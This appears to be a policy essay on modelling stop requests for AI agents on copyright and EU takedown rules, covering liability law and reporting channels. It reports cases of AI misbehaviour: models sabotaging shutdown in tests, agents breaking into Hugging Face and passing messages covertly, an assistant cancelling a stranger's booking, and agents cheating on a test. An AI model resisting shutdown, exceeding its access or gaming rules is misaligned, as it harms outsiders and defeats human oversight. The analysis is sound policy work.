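# Notice-and-takedown rules and trusted flaggers as models for requests to stop an AI agent

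## What a stop request is, and how the two takedown systems work

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task by taking many actions in outside systems, with little human supervision. It may send messages, place orders, change files or query other companies' services for hours at a time. When an agent harms people who never chose to use it, they usually cannot switch it off and have to ask someone who can. A stop request is a message in which an outsider asks whoever controls a particular agent to halt or restrict it.

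The law of online content has dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. A photographer who finds her picture on a stranger's page cannot delete it herself, so she complains to the company that hosts the page, and the company decides what to do. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 governs such complaints about copyright. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 governs complaints about all kinds of illegal content, and gives priority to those from officially recognised organisations, called trusted flaggers. Both laws are possible models for handling stop requests, but neither legislature was writing about AI agents, so applying the rules to them is inference rather than settled law.

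### Who is involved, and what each can switch off

Suppose a retailer sets an agent to check competitors' prices overnight. One competitor is a small company that sells bicycle parts and runs a public interface where other programs can request prices from its server. The retailer wants each price once a night, but because of a wrong setting, the agent repeats a request whenever the answer is late. The server slows under the load, more answers arrive late, and the agent sends more requests. By two in the morning, while the retailer's owner is asleep, the agent is sending forty requests a second and the small company's customers can no longer place orders.

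The retailer is the operator, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its task. The agent calls an AI model over the internet. The model vendor is the company that runs this model and bills the retailer's account. The program that drives the agent runs on a rented server, and the host is the owner of that server. The bicycle-parts company is the affected party, someone harmed by an agent they neither deployed nor control.

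*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law halts dangerous systems, distinguishes the model from the conventional program that executes its requests. When a model is asked to send an email, it only produces a request, and the program that holds the account sends the email. This distinction helps in finding the switches. Whatever the model produces, people can halt the agent by revoking the program's credentials (its passwords and digital keys), closing an account or cutting a connection. For the retailer's agent, the switches are roughly as follows.

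| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The task, the settings and the agent's logs, but not necessarily the effect on outsiders | The whole agent, or a single task, target or credential |
| Model vendor | The traffic between the agent and the model | The account, and with it every agent that depends on that account |
| Host | Which customer rents the server, and how much traffic leaves it | The server or its connection, along with anything else running there |
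| Affected party | The requests that reach its own systems, and the network addresses they come from | Only its own side: it can block addresses or close its interface, and may shut out real customers |

No party in the table has all the information. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that many providers of computing power and many deployers of AI already monitor their own systems, but may never see what an agent does to others downstream. The affected party sees the damage but not its source. If the operator runs everything on its own machines, including the model, the affected party has no vendor or host to contact.

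Cutting off the model may not stop the activity either. Chan and colleagues point out that agents can write their own software. If the retailer's agent has written a small script to fetch the prices, that script could keep running after the vendor closes the account. Perez treats this as a general feature of agents, because many actors share control and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

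A stop request is better addressed to a person or company that can check who is asking than to the agent itself. Perez collects evidence of two problems with relying on the agent. The first is that it may resist. In more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models, Schlatter and colleagues found models sabotaging a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs for some models, even under explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Those tests were stylised, and a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios by Chen and colleagues put resistance to shutdown at only about 16%. The second problem is that agents can be too compliant. A stranger who had renamed himself to look like one agent's owner told it to shut down, erase its files and give him its administrator rights, and the agent did all three without checking who he was. A stop request will often be for a pause, a reversible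 halt that keeps the agent's state and logs, rather than for permanent termination.

### The DMCA and the DSA in outline

Under the DMCA, a copyright owner sends the service a notice, a formal complaint that identifies specific material and explains why it is unlawful. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the service must then act "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it, and must promptly tell the user who posted it. That user can send a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The service then restores the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the complainant first reports having sued the user. No service has to take part, but those that do gain a safe harbor, which protects them from paying damages for their users' infringements as long as they meet the conditions.

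The DSA lets anyone send a notice about any kind of illegal content. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, requires hosting services to provide an easy electronic channel for notices and to decide on each one in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner. The service must tell the sender what it decided and, if it restricts the content, give the person who posted it a statement of reasons. On all but the smallest online platforms, both people have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and both can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding. These platforms must also handle notices from trusted flaggers first. National regulators award that status to organisations that have proven expertise, are independent from platforms and work carefully. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital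 Services Act (DSA)* explains that their notices get priority because they are expected to be more accurate than an average user's, and that the platform alone still decides whether to remove anything.

Under the DMCA, a service can remove material when a notice meets the formal requirements and leave the user and the complainant to dispute who is right, whereas the DSA requires a platform to make its own decision and explain it. Someone handling a stop request overnight would therefore have a quite different job under each model.

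### How an agent differs from a posted file

A DSA notice should give the content's exact electronic location, such as a web address, and a DMCA notice must contain enough information for the service to find the material. Anyone who opens the link can see what the complaint is about. The bicycle-parts company has only a list of network addresses, and Chan and colleagues warn that these can change and that several users may share one. The company needs to identify an agent instance, their term for one running copy of an agent with its own user, tools, memory and history, because two instances of the same software can behave differently and deserve different treatment. An agent can also create sub-agents to split up its work, and the access tokens that online services issue today do not link those sub-agents to the agent that created them. Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs, somewhat like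 aircraft tail numbers, but concede that an ID is useful only if other parties can recognise it.

Files also move, in a sense, since a work can reappear online after a takedown. The U.S. Copyright Office tells owners that they may then be looking at a different copy. But someone usually has to post that copy, while an agent can spread across several services in the ordinary course of its task. A single action by an agent may also show very little. Each request that the small company receives is an ordinary price query, and the harm comes from how rapidly the requests arrive. Perez describes a related difficulty with agents that gradually cross a line through small steps that each look sensible.

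Delay also matters. At forty requests a second, the retailer's agent sends 144,000 an hour, so if the owner wakes at seven, the small company will have received another 720,000 since two o'clock. An illegal video left up overnight can also do grave harm, and quickly if it spreads, but that harm depends on people finding and watching it, while the agent's does not. There is even less time to act when agents control physical equipment, and Perez notes that a stop command a few seconds late may arrive after the injury.

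Slow procedures also hurt the operator. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on interrupting agents, describes current coding agents as routinely running for minutes to hours. Ten business days is a tolerable wait to restore a wrongly removed photograph, but restoring an agent two weeks after it was mistakenly halted in the middle of a two-hour job is almost useless.

A service can normally restore a file it has removed, but halting an agent midway can itself do damage. Perez compares this to a process plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained staff have to shut the plant down in a set order. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lists what faults partway through an agent's work can leave behind, including half-finished changes, outdated values and messages that nobody can recall. The paper covers technical faults rather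 than requests from outsiders, but a sudden halt can leave work unfinished in much the same way. If the retailer's agent were also copying its findings into the retailer's own price list, stopping it halfway would leave old prices on half the catalogue.

Restarting does not always repair this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that payments, sent messages and deleted files often cannot be literally undone because they lie outside the agent's control. Only 27 of the 435 research works it reviewed, about 6%, provide any mechanism for rolling actions back, though this is at best a rough guide to commercial products. Some outside systems do allow reversal, and Chan and colleagues mention that banks can void fraudulent transactions. The harm a halt causes also depends partly on how the operator has prepared before any stop request arrives. The Atomix system, for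 example, holds back an agent's effects where it can until a group of related steps is complete. If the work is interrupted, it discards the effects it has not yet released and tries to compensate for the reversible ones that it has. Mohammadi and colleagues found that this improved clean recovery in tests with deliberately introduced faults.

A gentler option is to leave the agent running and instruct it to avoid the small company's server, but it may not reliably follow the new instruction. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six strong models on web tasks in which a user added, revised or withdrew instructions partway through. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions. This evidence is indirect, because the changes came from the agents' own users rather than from a stranger's complaint, but it still favours a limit that the operator enforces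 in the surrounding program over another instruction to the model.

The last difference is who is responsible for the harm. A platform hosts other people's material, and the DMCA's safe harbor protects it against claims over what its users did. The retailer is responsible for what its agent does, because it chose the task and deployed the agent, and the agent is not a legal entity. Sending the retailer a stop request is more like asking the person who posted a picture to delete it. If the retailer halts its agent needlessly, it bears most of the loss itself, so it has little need for a counter-notice. It may also be reluctant to believe the complaint. The model vendor and the host are much more like platforms. They carry a customer's activity, know little about its purpose, and hurt that customer if they stop it wrongly. The takedown rules therefore fit the vendor and the host better than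 they fit an operator like the retailer, even though the operator can usually stop the harmful activity most precisely.

### Two errors

Anyone who decides on a stop request can make two errors, leaving a harmful agent running or halting a harmless one. Perez illustrates both errors with a simple stop device, the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The stop button was marked, and anyone could have pressed it without permission. But such open access also lets people press the button without cause, and a sudden stop can injure riders.

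The record on AI systems so far consists mostly of failures to stop them. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle, the missing element was mostly legal authority for deepfakes, fraud and similar harms, and mostly technical capacity for agents. That limits what any notice procedure can achieve, because an operator with no means of stopping an agent cannot comply with even a well-written request. The figure also doesn't show how often people stop harmless systems, because a collection of harmful incidents is unlikely to include those cases.

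A stop is wrongful if the agent was doing nothing to justify it. For example, a rival of the retailer might write to the model vendor and falsely claim that the retailer's price agent is flooding its server. The vendor cannot see the rival's server to check the claim, and it closes the retailer's account. This also stops the retailer's customer-service agent, which runs on the same account.

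## Where an affected party can turn today

Before the bicycle-parts company can send a stop request, it has to work out who should receive it. In July 2026, two well-known AI companies had the same difficulty after one company's agents broke into the other's systems. Neither company realised whose agents they were until a week after the intrusion ended.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says it was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. OpenAI set the task, supplied the models and ran the environment, so a single company could have halted all the agents. The retailer, by contrast, shares those roles with a model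 vendor and a host.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. The company cut off their access itself on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary that relays Hugging Face's timeline. By then the agents had obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company blamed "an autonomous AI agent" but did not know who was responsible, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

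OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its network, but staff did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source of the attack, and said so publicly on 21 July.

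This account of how the companies made the connection is OpenAI's own. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did but, by agreement with OpenAI, not the company's investigation process. The three researchers work at METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, and did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

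Hugging Face and OpenAI were therefore in touch about the attack three days before they realised that OpenAI's agents were behind it. Hugging Face knew how to reach OpenAI but did not know that it was the company to contact, so a complaints address on OpenAI's website would not have helped. A shared channel might have helped if Hugging Face could have sent the server name and account details to every large AI laboratory at once and each had searched its own logs. The laboratories would still have had to trace an agent from such details quickly.

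A stop request could have shortened the attack only if it had arrived very early. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' activity peaked on 11 July. By the next morning, many of their runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the reviewers identified, and activity against Hugging Face had dropped sharply. A request that reached OpenAI on the afternoon of 11 July might have prevented much of the damage, but Hugging Face could not have sent one before it noticed the intrusion. A request sent on 13 July would have added little to what Hugging Face achieved that day by cutting off access.

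A later request would still have been useful to OpenAI. Its tests continued after 13 July, and on 19 July agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI stopped the evaluation only after an alert that day. If someone had told the company on 16 July that one of its servers appeared in Hugging Face's records, it might have acted three days sooner.

OpenAI might also have decided not to act. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted its staff to suspicious scanning inside the research environment. They traced it to the same kind of evaluation and discovered that the agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff had access to internal records, but still advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.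 If Hugging Face had messaged them in July, the staff would have learned that the agents were damaging another company's systems, which they could not have known in June.

### Requests with nothing left to stop, or no certain recipient

Another case involving OpenAI took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026, its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. The government could not ask anyone to stop an intrusion it did not know about. If the access ended within a day, a stop request would have come too late even if officials had noticed the intrusion the next morning. An earlier warning from OpenAI would have been more useful than a stop request, because officials could then have checked their records and secured the portal.

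Harm can also be complete after a single action. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. Halting the assistant afterward could at most have protected the next person on the list. To get the place back, the stranger needed the gym to reverse the cancellation, and may not have known that an agent was involved.

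In other cases the activity continues, but outsiders are not sure who is behind it. In September 2026, Reuters documented thousands of agents using an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that people believed the agents were OpenAI's and that volunteer researchers kept finding new sites where such agents had gathered. A stop request might have ended the activity on the wiki, but the sender could not have been sure that OpenAI was the right company to ask.

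The owner of such a site, or the company that hosts it, could at least delete the pages, much as it would after an ordinary takedown notice. This would remove the agents' meeting place but leave the agents running. OpenAI's experience suggests that this may achieve little. On 5 and 6 July, its staff restricted the internal service that agents had turned into a message board. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave each other messages on the same service.

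The runaway price agent is a much better case for a stop request than any of these. The harm continues for hours, the bicycle-parts company notices it at once, and stopping the agent would let the company's customers place orders again. But the company needs a way to get its complaint to the retailer, or to the retailer's model vendor or host, before morning.

### What Chan and colleagues proposed

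*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues that proposed agent IDs, also outlines a system for reporting incidents. The system needs tools that let people and agents collect information about an incident and file a report, someone to filter the reports, and someone to analyse and respond to them at scale. The paper defines an incident as an event that could result in harm, so people and agents can report one before any damage occurs.

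The paper calls for agents as well as people to file reports. An agent that deals with many other agents may see things that no human does. If a retailer's agent sent a malicious instruction to another company's agent, for example, the retailer would not observe the effect, but the receiving agent might. Outside reports matter most for an agent that runs entirely on its operator's own machines, because no vendor or host can monitor it. The paper leaves open which organisation should respond to incidents involving such agents.

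Filtering is necessary because false reports are easy to produce. Chan and colleagues expect agents to become better at writing convincing ones, and warn that attackers could flood a reporting system to distract regulators from real incidents. One remedy they suggest is identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company, so that a reporting system could check who stands behind a report. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only to authorised parties. They also raise, as a question for research, the option of accepting reports only from senders who can prove that they are human. That would keep out automated floods but also exclude the agents whose reports they hope to collect.

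The paper also proposes rollbacks, which void or undo what an agent has done, and a way for people to request them. The stranger on the gym's waitlist could have used this. The paper warns that easy reversal could make developers and users less careful, because someone else would bear the consequences of their mistakes. It suggests addressing this through insurance terms, such as offering rollbacks only to users who pay a premium.

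Chan and colleagues surveyed existing reporting systems and found that some civil society organisations accept reports about a wide range of AI incidents, but that no mechanism committed governments or industry to respond. Someone who files such a report adds to a public record, which may help researchers later, but has no assurance that anyone will contact the operator. These systems were also designed only for human reporters. Chan and colleagues expect that holding companies accountable for incidents will probably require some government intervention, since a company that reports its own failures risks its reputation.

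Even a well-run incident database has limited information. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting relies largely on public data and so misses sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. An affected party doesn't have those records either, so it can describe the damage, but only the operator or another company that handles the agent's data can explain why the agent caused it.

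Chan and colleagues draw their models of incident reporting from whistleblower programmes in finance, public reporting of driving offences and the reporting of cybersecurity vulnerabilities. They mention social media takedowns only as an example of a rollback. Their proposal is mainly a way to learn from incidents and prevent later ones, and it includes no procedure for deciding whether to halt a particular agent at an outsider's request.

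### The channels that exist

The table compares three kinds of channel that were open by September 2026 with one that was still a proposal.

| Channel | Who may report | Who reads the report | Must anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories' own forms and support lines | Mostly users and security researchers | The laboratory | OpenAI's phone line guarantees no follow-up |
| AI Contact Hotline | Agents with very limited internet access, and people | Human researchers | They have no power to halt someone else's agent |
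| AI Agent Hotline | Agents with full internet access, and people | Human researchers, and the public for reports marked as open | Again, no power to halt the agent |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (draft) | Member organisations | The exchange, while members notify affected organisations directly | Members must notify and report, but the proposal names no duty to halt an agent |

Some laboratories run bug bounty programmes, which pay people who find flaws in their products. Chan and colleagues also mention a form that lets OpenAI's users flag a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, as illegal or not working. Neither fits the bicycle-parts company well, because it has not found a flaw in a model and does not use the product it is complaining about. It may not know which laboratory's model the agent runs on.

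The small company's owner could also call OpenAI's telephone line at two in the morning without a ChatGPT account, but an AI agent would answer. According to OpenAI's help page, this agent cannot submit a report, connect the caller to a person, start an account review or guarantee a follow-up. If it directs callers to another reporting option, they have to complete that process themselves. These limits are understandable because OpenAI describes the line as a service for general questions, but they make it useless for getting an agent stopped.

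Two channels specifically for reports about agents appeared in September 2026. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes them as a way for agents to report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three reviewers of the Hugging Face intrusion, built the AI Contact Hotline for agents in closed test environments, which often can only fetch web pages from the internet. Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* explains that the agent writes its report into the web address it requests, where the hotline's server can read it. The AI Agent Hotline serves agents with full internet access, which can send a report with an ordinary command, without a browser or email account.

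Both hotlines also let people file reports by hand, so the bicycle-parts company could describe its overloaded server to either one. A researcher who recognised the pattern might know whom to call, but could not revoke the agent's credentials or close the retailer's account. The hotline adds a step between the affected party and the people who can halt the agent, so it helps only if the researcher can identify those people faster than the small company could.

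Reports also need checking. Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* points out that an agent may be mistaken or someone may manipulate its report. This matters particularly for the AI Agent Hotline, where a sender can mark a report as public, because a false accusation could hurt an operator before anyone has examined it.

There is little evidence yet on whether agents will use the hotlines. Diario Popular describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 difficult mathematical problems and told them to follow the rules or risk losing their reward. One agent found a way to submit an answer without solving the problem, and many others copied it. Another agent then reported the cheating publicly, and a growing number sided with it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the same article, only five or six agents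 considered reporting what the others were doing, and none did. The experiment had an explicit rule against cheating and an audience of other agents, so it is weak evidence of whether an agent would alert an outsider.

Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* mentions three reports by agents so far, two of them about an incident at Hugging Face. If this means the July intrusion, both reports came about two months too late to stop it. The AI Agent Hotline also offers instructions that developers can copy into their agents and that tell the agents to immediately report credible signs of unauthorised access or misuse of credentials. This could produce earlier reports, but only from agents whose developers add the instructions.

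The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would make companies responsible for reporting incidents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes it as a draft by the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the security company CrowdStrike. AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud providers and independent researchers could take part, and government agencies could observe but not control it. Members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses and any AI system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission.

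After an incident, a member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, it would publish a preliminary account within 30 days. Within 90 days, it would explain what it had fixed. It would also have to preserve the agent's prompts, actions and permissions as evidence. A company would still have to report an incident if it had mistaken a real system for a simulated one, because under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

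These rules would have made little difference to the final stage of the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI informed Hugging Face the same day it made the connection. They would have mattered more for Medicare. If OpenAI had been a member, it would have had to notify the Australian government as soon as possible after learning of the access in August. The bicycle-parts company might get nothing from SAFE, because the price agent uses a public interface and its access may not count as unauthorised. The notification rule that Axios describes covers affected organisations, so it would probably not help the stranger on the gym's waitlist, who is an individual.

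SAFE would also send information the wrong way for a stop request, from the operator that discovers a problem to the affected party. The bicycle-parts company has discovered a problem and needs to tell the operator. The draft comes closest to encouraging a halt in its rule about agents that keep probing a target. An operator that suspects something is wrong and lets its agent continue would have to report that too, which gives it some reason to pause the agent.

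The alliance relies on companies to join voluntarily. An Nvidia vice president told Axios that the alliance's model is NASA's aviation safety reporting system, in which investigators can draw on data from an aircraft's flight recorder. But SAFE has no formal safe harbor for a company that discloses damaging details about its own agents. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. The alliance was still collecting comments on the draft, so companies had not yet had to decide whether to report a serious incident under it.

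## Giving the recipient a reason to act

Even when a stop request reaches the right company, that company must be willing to act. The bicycle-parts company can offer the retailer's model vendor nothing for halting the price agent, and halting it may annoy the retailer, a paying customer. Companies that host online content are in much the same position when a stranger complains about a user's file, yet they usually comply. In December 2023, Meta received 342,000 reports of copyright infringement and removed 83% of the reported material.

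### Why services obey notices

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a copyright owner who wins in the United States can claim between $750 and $30,000 per work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A host liable on these terms for millions of users' files might go out of business.

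Section 512(c), the part of the DMCA for services that store users' material, takes this risk away if the host meets certain conditions. The host must not know that particular material infringes copyright, or know of facts that make the infringement obvious. Once it does know, or receives a notice in the proper form, it must remove the material expeditiously. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also name someone to receive notices and have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The host does not have to search for infringements, so it can usually wait until someone complains.

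The DMCA also protects a host that removes lawful material in good faith. The user cannot hold the host liable for the mistake as long as the host tells the user about the removal and handles any counter-notice properly. A host can therefore safely comply with a doubtful notice, but if it refuses, it may have to defend the user's conduct in court.

Under Article 6 of the DSA, a host is not liable for illegal material that a user stores with it if the host does not know about the material, or acts expeditiously once it does. Under Article 16(3), a notice gives the host this knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. A host therefore loses its protection if it fails to act on a clear notice about a specific item, but not merely because it fails to act on one that raises a difficult legal question. Losing the protection does not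 automatically make the host liable, because the person harmed still has to show that the host broke some other rule, often one of national law.

Immunity without such conditions gives a service no reason to act. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from most claims over what their users post, except in a few areas such as copyright and trademarks. The plaintiff in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) received death threats after someone posted his telephone number in fake advertisements for tasteless T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing. He accused AOL of taking too long to remove the posts, but the court held that AOL was immune even if it had known they were defamatory.

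### What an operator, a vendor and a host have to lose

The retailer has no comparable immunity to lose, because the price agent acts on its behalf. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot wrote. However, that customer had relied on the airline's advice, whereas the bicycle-parts company has no dealings with the retailer.

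A company that is responsible in principle may still have little reason to act if the affected party is unlikely to win in court. Haykel notes that US claimants generally have to prove that the defendant caused their injury, and often that the defendant could have foreseen it. Both are difficult to prove when several companies build and run an agent together. Courts also lack clear standards for what a careful developer or deployer would have done. A stop request would at least help show foreseeability, because a retailer that had read it could hardly claim that further damage was unexpected. It would also give a court a starting point for counting the damage that the retailer could have prevented.

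The retailer might argue that the bicycle-parts company was partly to blame, because its public interface did not limit how fast anyone could query it. Haykel counts five US jurisdictions, including Virginia and the District of Columbia, where claimants who are even 1% at fault recover nothing. In another 33 states, they recover nothing once their share of the fault reaches or passes half. Haykel is mainly concerned about people who use agents themselves, but the same rules could reduce what an outsider recovers.

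The company that rents out the server looks more like the services that the takedown laws protect, and the DSA counts cloud computing as a hosting service. But the DMCA's immunity covers only copyright, so the host does not risk losing it by ignoring a complaint about an overloaded server. The DSA covers all kinds of illegal content, but a program that sends ordinary price queries too quickly probably isn't illegal content. Even if it were, the host might need a detailed legal examination to tell, and then the complaint would not give it actual knowledge under Article 16(3).

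The model vendor is harder to classify, because a host stores what its customers supply, whereas the vendor's own model produces the requests that the agent's program carries out. It is unsettled whether a vendor is liable for harm done by a customer's agent. Haykel argues that developers can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else, because they control an AI system's design, training data and safety measures. This argument is weaker for the price agent, since the retailer chose the wrong setting and could have corrected it at almost no cost. But while the agent is running and the retailer's owner is asleep, the vendor may be able to stop the harm more cheaply than anyone else available.

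### Notice and takedown without a statute

Legislators may not need a special law to make vendors and hosts respond to complaints. Graeme Dinwoodie, reviewing an article by the law professor Michael Goodyear for the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, explains how takedown systems also grew out of ordinary liability rules. US trademark law has no equivalent of the DMCA, and Section 230 does not cover trademarks, but platforms still remove infringing listings when trademark owners complain.

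Online marketplaces act on trademark owners' notices because of secondary liability, which makes one person answer for another's wrong. In 1982, the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying a product to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. A federal appeals court applied this test to the internet in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), where the jeweller had sued over counterfeits sold on the auction site. The court held that eBay was not liable just because it knew that some sellers offered fakes. It would have been liable if it had known about particular listings and left them up, but it had removed them. A platform can therefore avoid liability by giving trademark owners a way to report specific listings and removing those that infringe.

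Goodyear examined the trademark policies of 45 large platforms and found that many had borrowed from the DMCA. The policies otherwise varied considerably, and only 17 platforms offered a counter-notice procedure for trademark complaints. A system that develops only in response to liability may protect complainants better than the people they accuse, because only the complainants pose a serious legal risk to the platform.

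Meta's figures suggest that platforms do not act on every trademark complaint. In December 2023, it removed 59% of the material that owners reported for trademark infringement, compared with 83% for copyright. The lack of a safe harbor for trademark claims may explain some of the difference, but Meta also removed 82% of reported counterfeits, for which US law provides no safe harbor either. Perhaps counterfeits are easier to recognise than other trademark infringement. If so, vendors and hosts might respond more readily to stop requests that they can easily verify.

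Dinwoodie concludes that notice and takedown would continue even without the statutory immunities. By the same reasoning, model vendors would set up their own procedures for stop requests if courts held them liable for knowingly continuing to serve a customer whose agent was harming someone. This reasoning depends on knowledge creating liability, a premise that a US copyright ruling largely rejected in March 2026.

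### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony Music and other copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a network address from which someone had infringed copyright. Cox sent warnings, then suspended accounts, and considered closing an account after 13 notices. During the period covered by the lawsuit, it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox maintained that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement reported to it.

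A jury awarded the owners $1 billion for 10,017 works, almost $100,000 each. Cox could not rely on the DMCA's safe harbor because an earlier ruling had found its policy on repeat infringers inadequate. An appeals court later threw out part of the verdict and ordered a new calculation of damages, but agreed that Cox was liable for serving subscribers it knew were infringing.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to prevent it is not enough.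 Ochoa (2026) observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the holding seemingly rejects a standard that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

Sony argued that the DMCA's safe harbor would be pointless if a provider could ignore known infringers without becoming liable. The majority replied that the DMCA only creates defences and does not make anyone liable. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wrote that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". She pointed out that an internet provider could now knowingly sell a connection to someone whose previous provider had cut him off for years of piracy.

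Lawyers expect the practical effect to be smaller. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most services will keep following the DMCA as an additional layer of protection. White & Case's *The Cox effect* warns online marketplaces that claimants may ask courts to infer intent from how a platform provides routine services. Both firms have reason to recommend caution to clients, and neither prediction shows how services will behave once they have tested the new limits.

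*Cox* also weakens the basis of Goodyear's account. The ruling applies only to copyright, and the Supreme Court did not overturn its 1982 trademark test. But Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues expect the reasoning to have significant implications for trademark cases. The trademark procedures show that ordinary liability can produce a takedown system, but courts can later remove the liability that supports it, as in *Cox*.

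A complaint about an agent could give the recipient better information than Cox had. Justice Sotomayor would have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, and accepted that a court can sometimes infer intent from what a defendant knew. In her view, Cox did not know enough, because each notice identified only a connection that a whole household or university might share. A model vendor can usually trace an agent to a single customer's account, so it might learn from a precise stop request whose activity it is supporting. But only one other justice joined Sotomayor's opinion, and even Sotomayor did not consider indifference sufficient.

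The bicycle-parts company would probably not be suing over copyright, so *Cox* would not decide its case. Another ruling that Justice Sotomayor discusses, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), is more discouraging for the company because it concerned aiding and abetting in general. The Supreme Court held that social media companies were not liable for a terrorist attack by ISIS, although they allegedly knew that its supporters used their platforms and did too little to remove them. So neither the affected party nor a model vendor in the United States can be sure whether the vendor would be liable for ignoring a stop request.

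### Immunity for those who act

A legislature could offer vendors and hosts immunity for harm caused by a customer's agent if they act on stop requests. To see how this might affect their decisions, suppose that leaving the price agent running until morning would cost the bicycle-parts company $4,000 if its complaint is true, and that halting the agent would cost the retailer $1,000 either way. Halting the agent lowers the two companies' combined expected loss if the complaint has more than a 25% chance of being true.

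The vendor, by contrast, might lose $10 in fees by halting the agent. If it would otherwise be liable for the $4,000, it would do best to halt the agent whenever the complaint had more than a 0.25% (one in 400) chance of being true. The vendor over-complies because the retailer bears most of the cost of a wrongful stop, and the same applies to the host. If the vendor would not be liable anyway, as *Cox* and *Taamneh* suggest may often be the case, immunity is worth nothing to it and this design gives it no reason to act.

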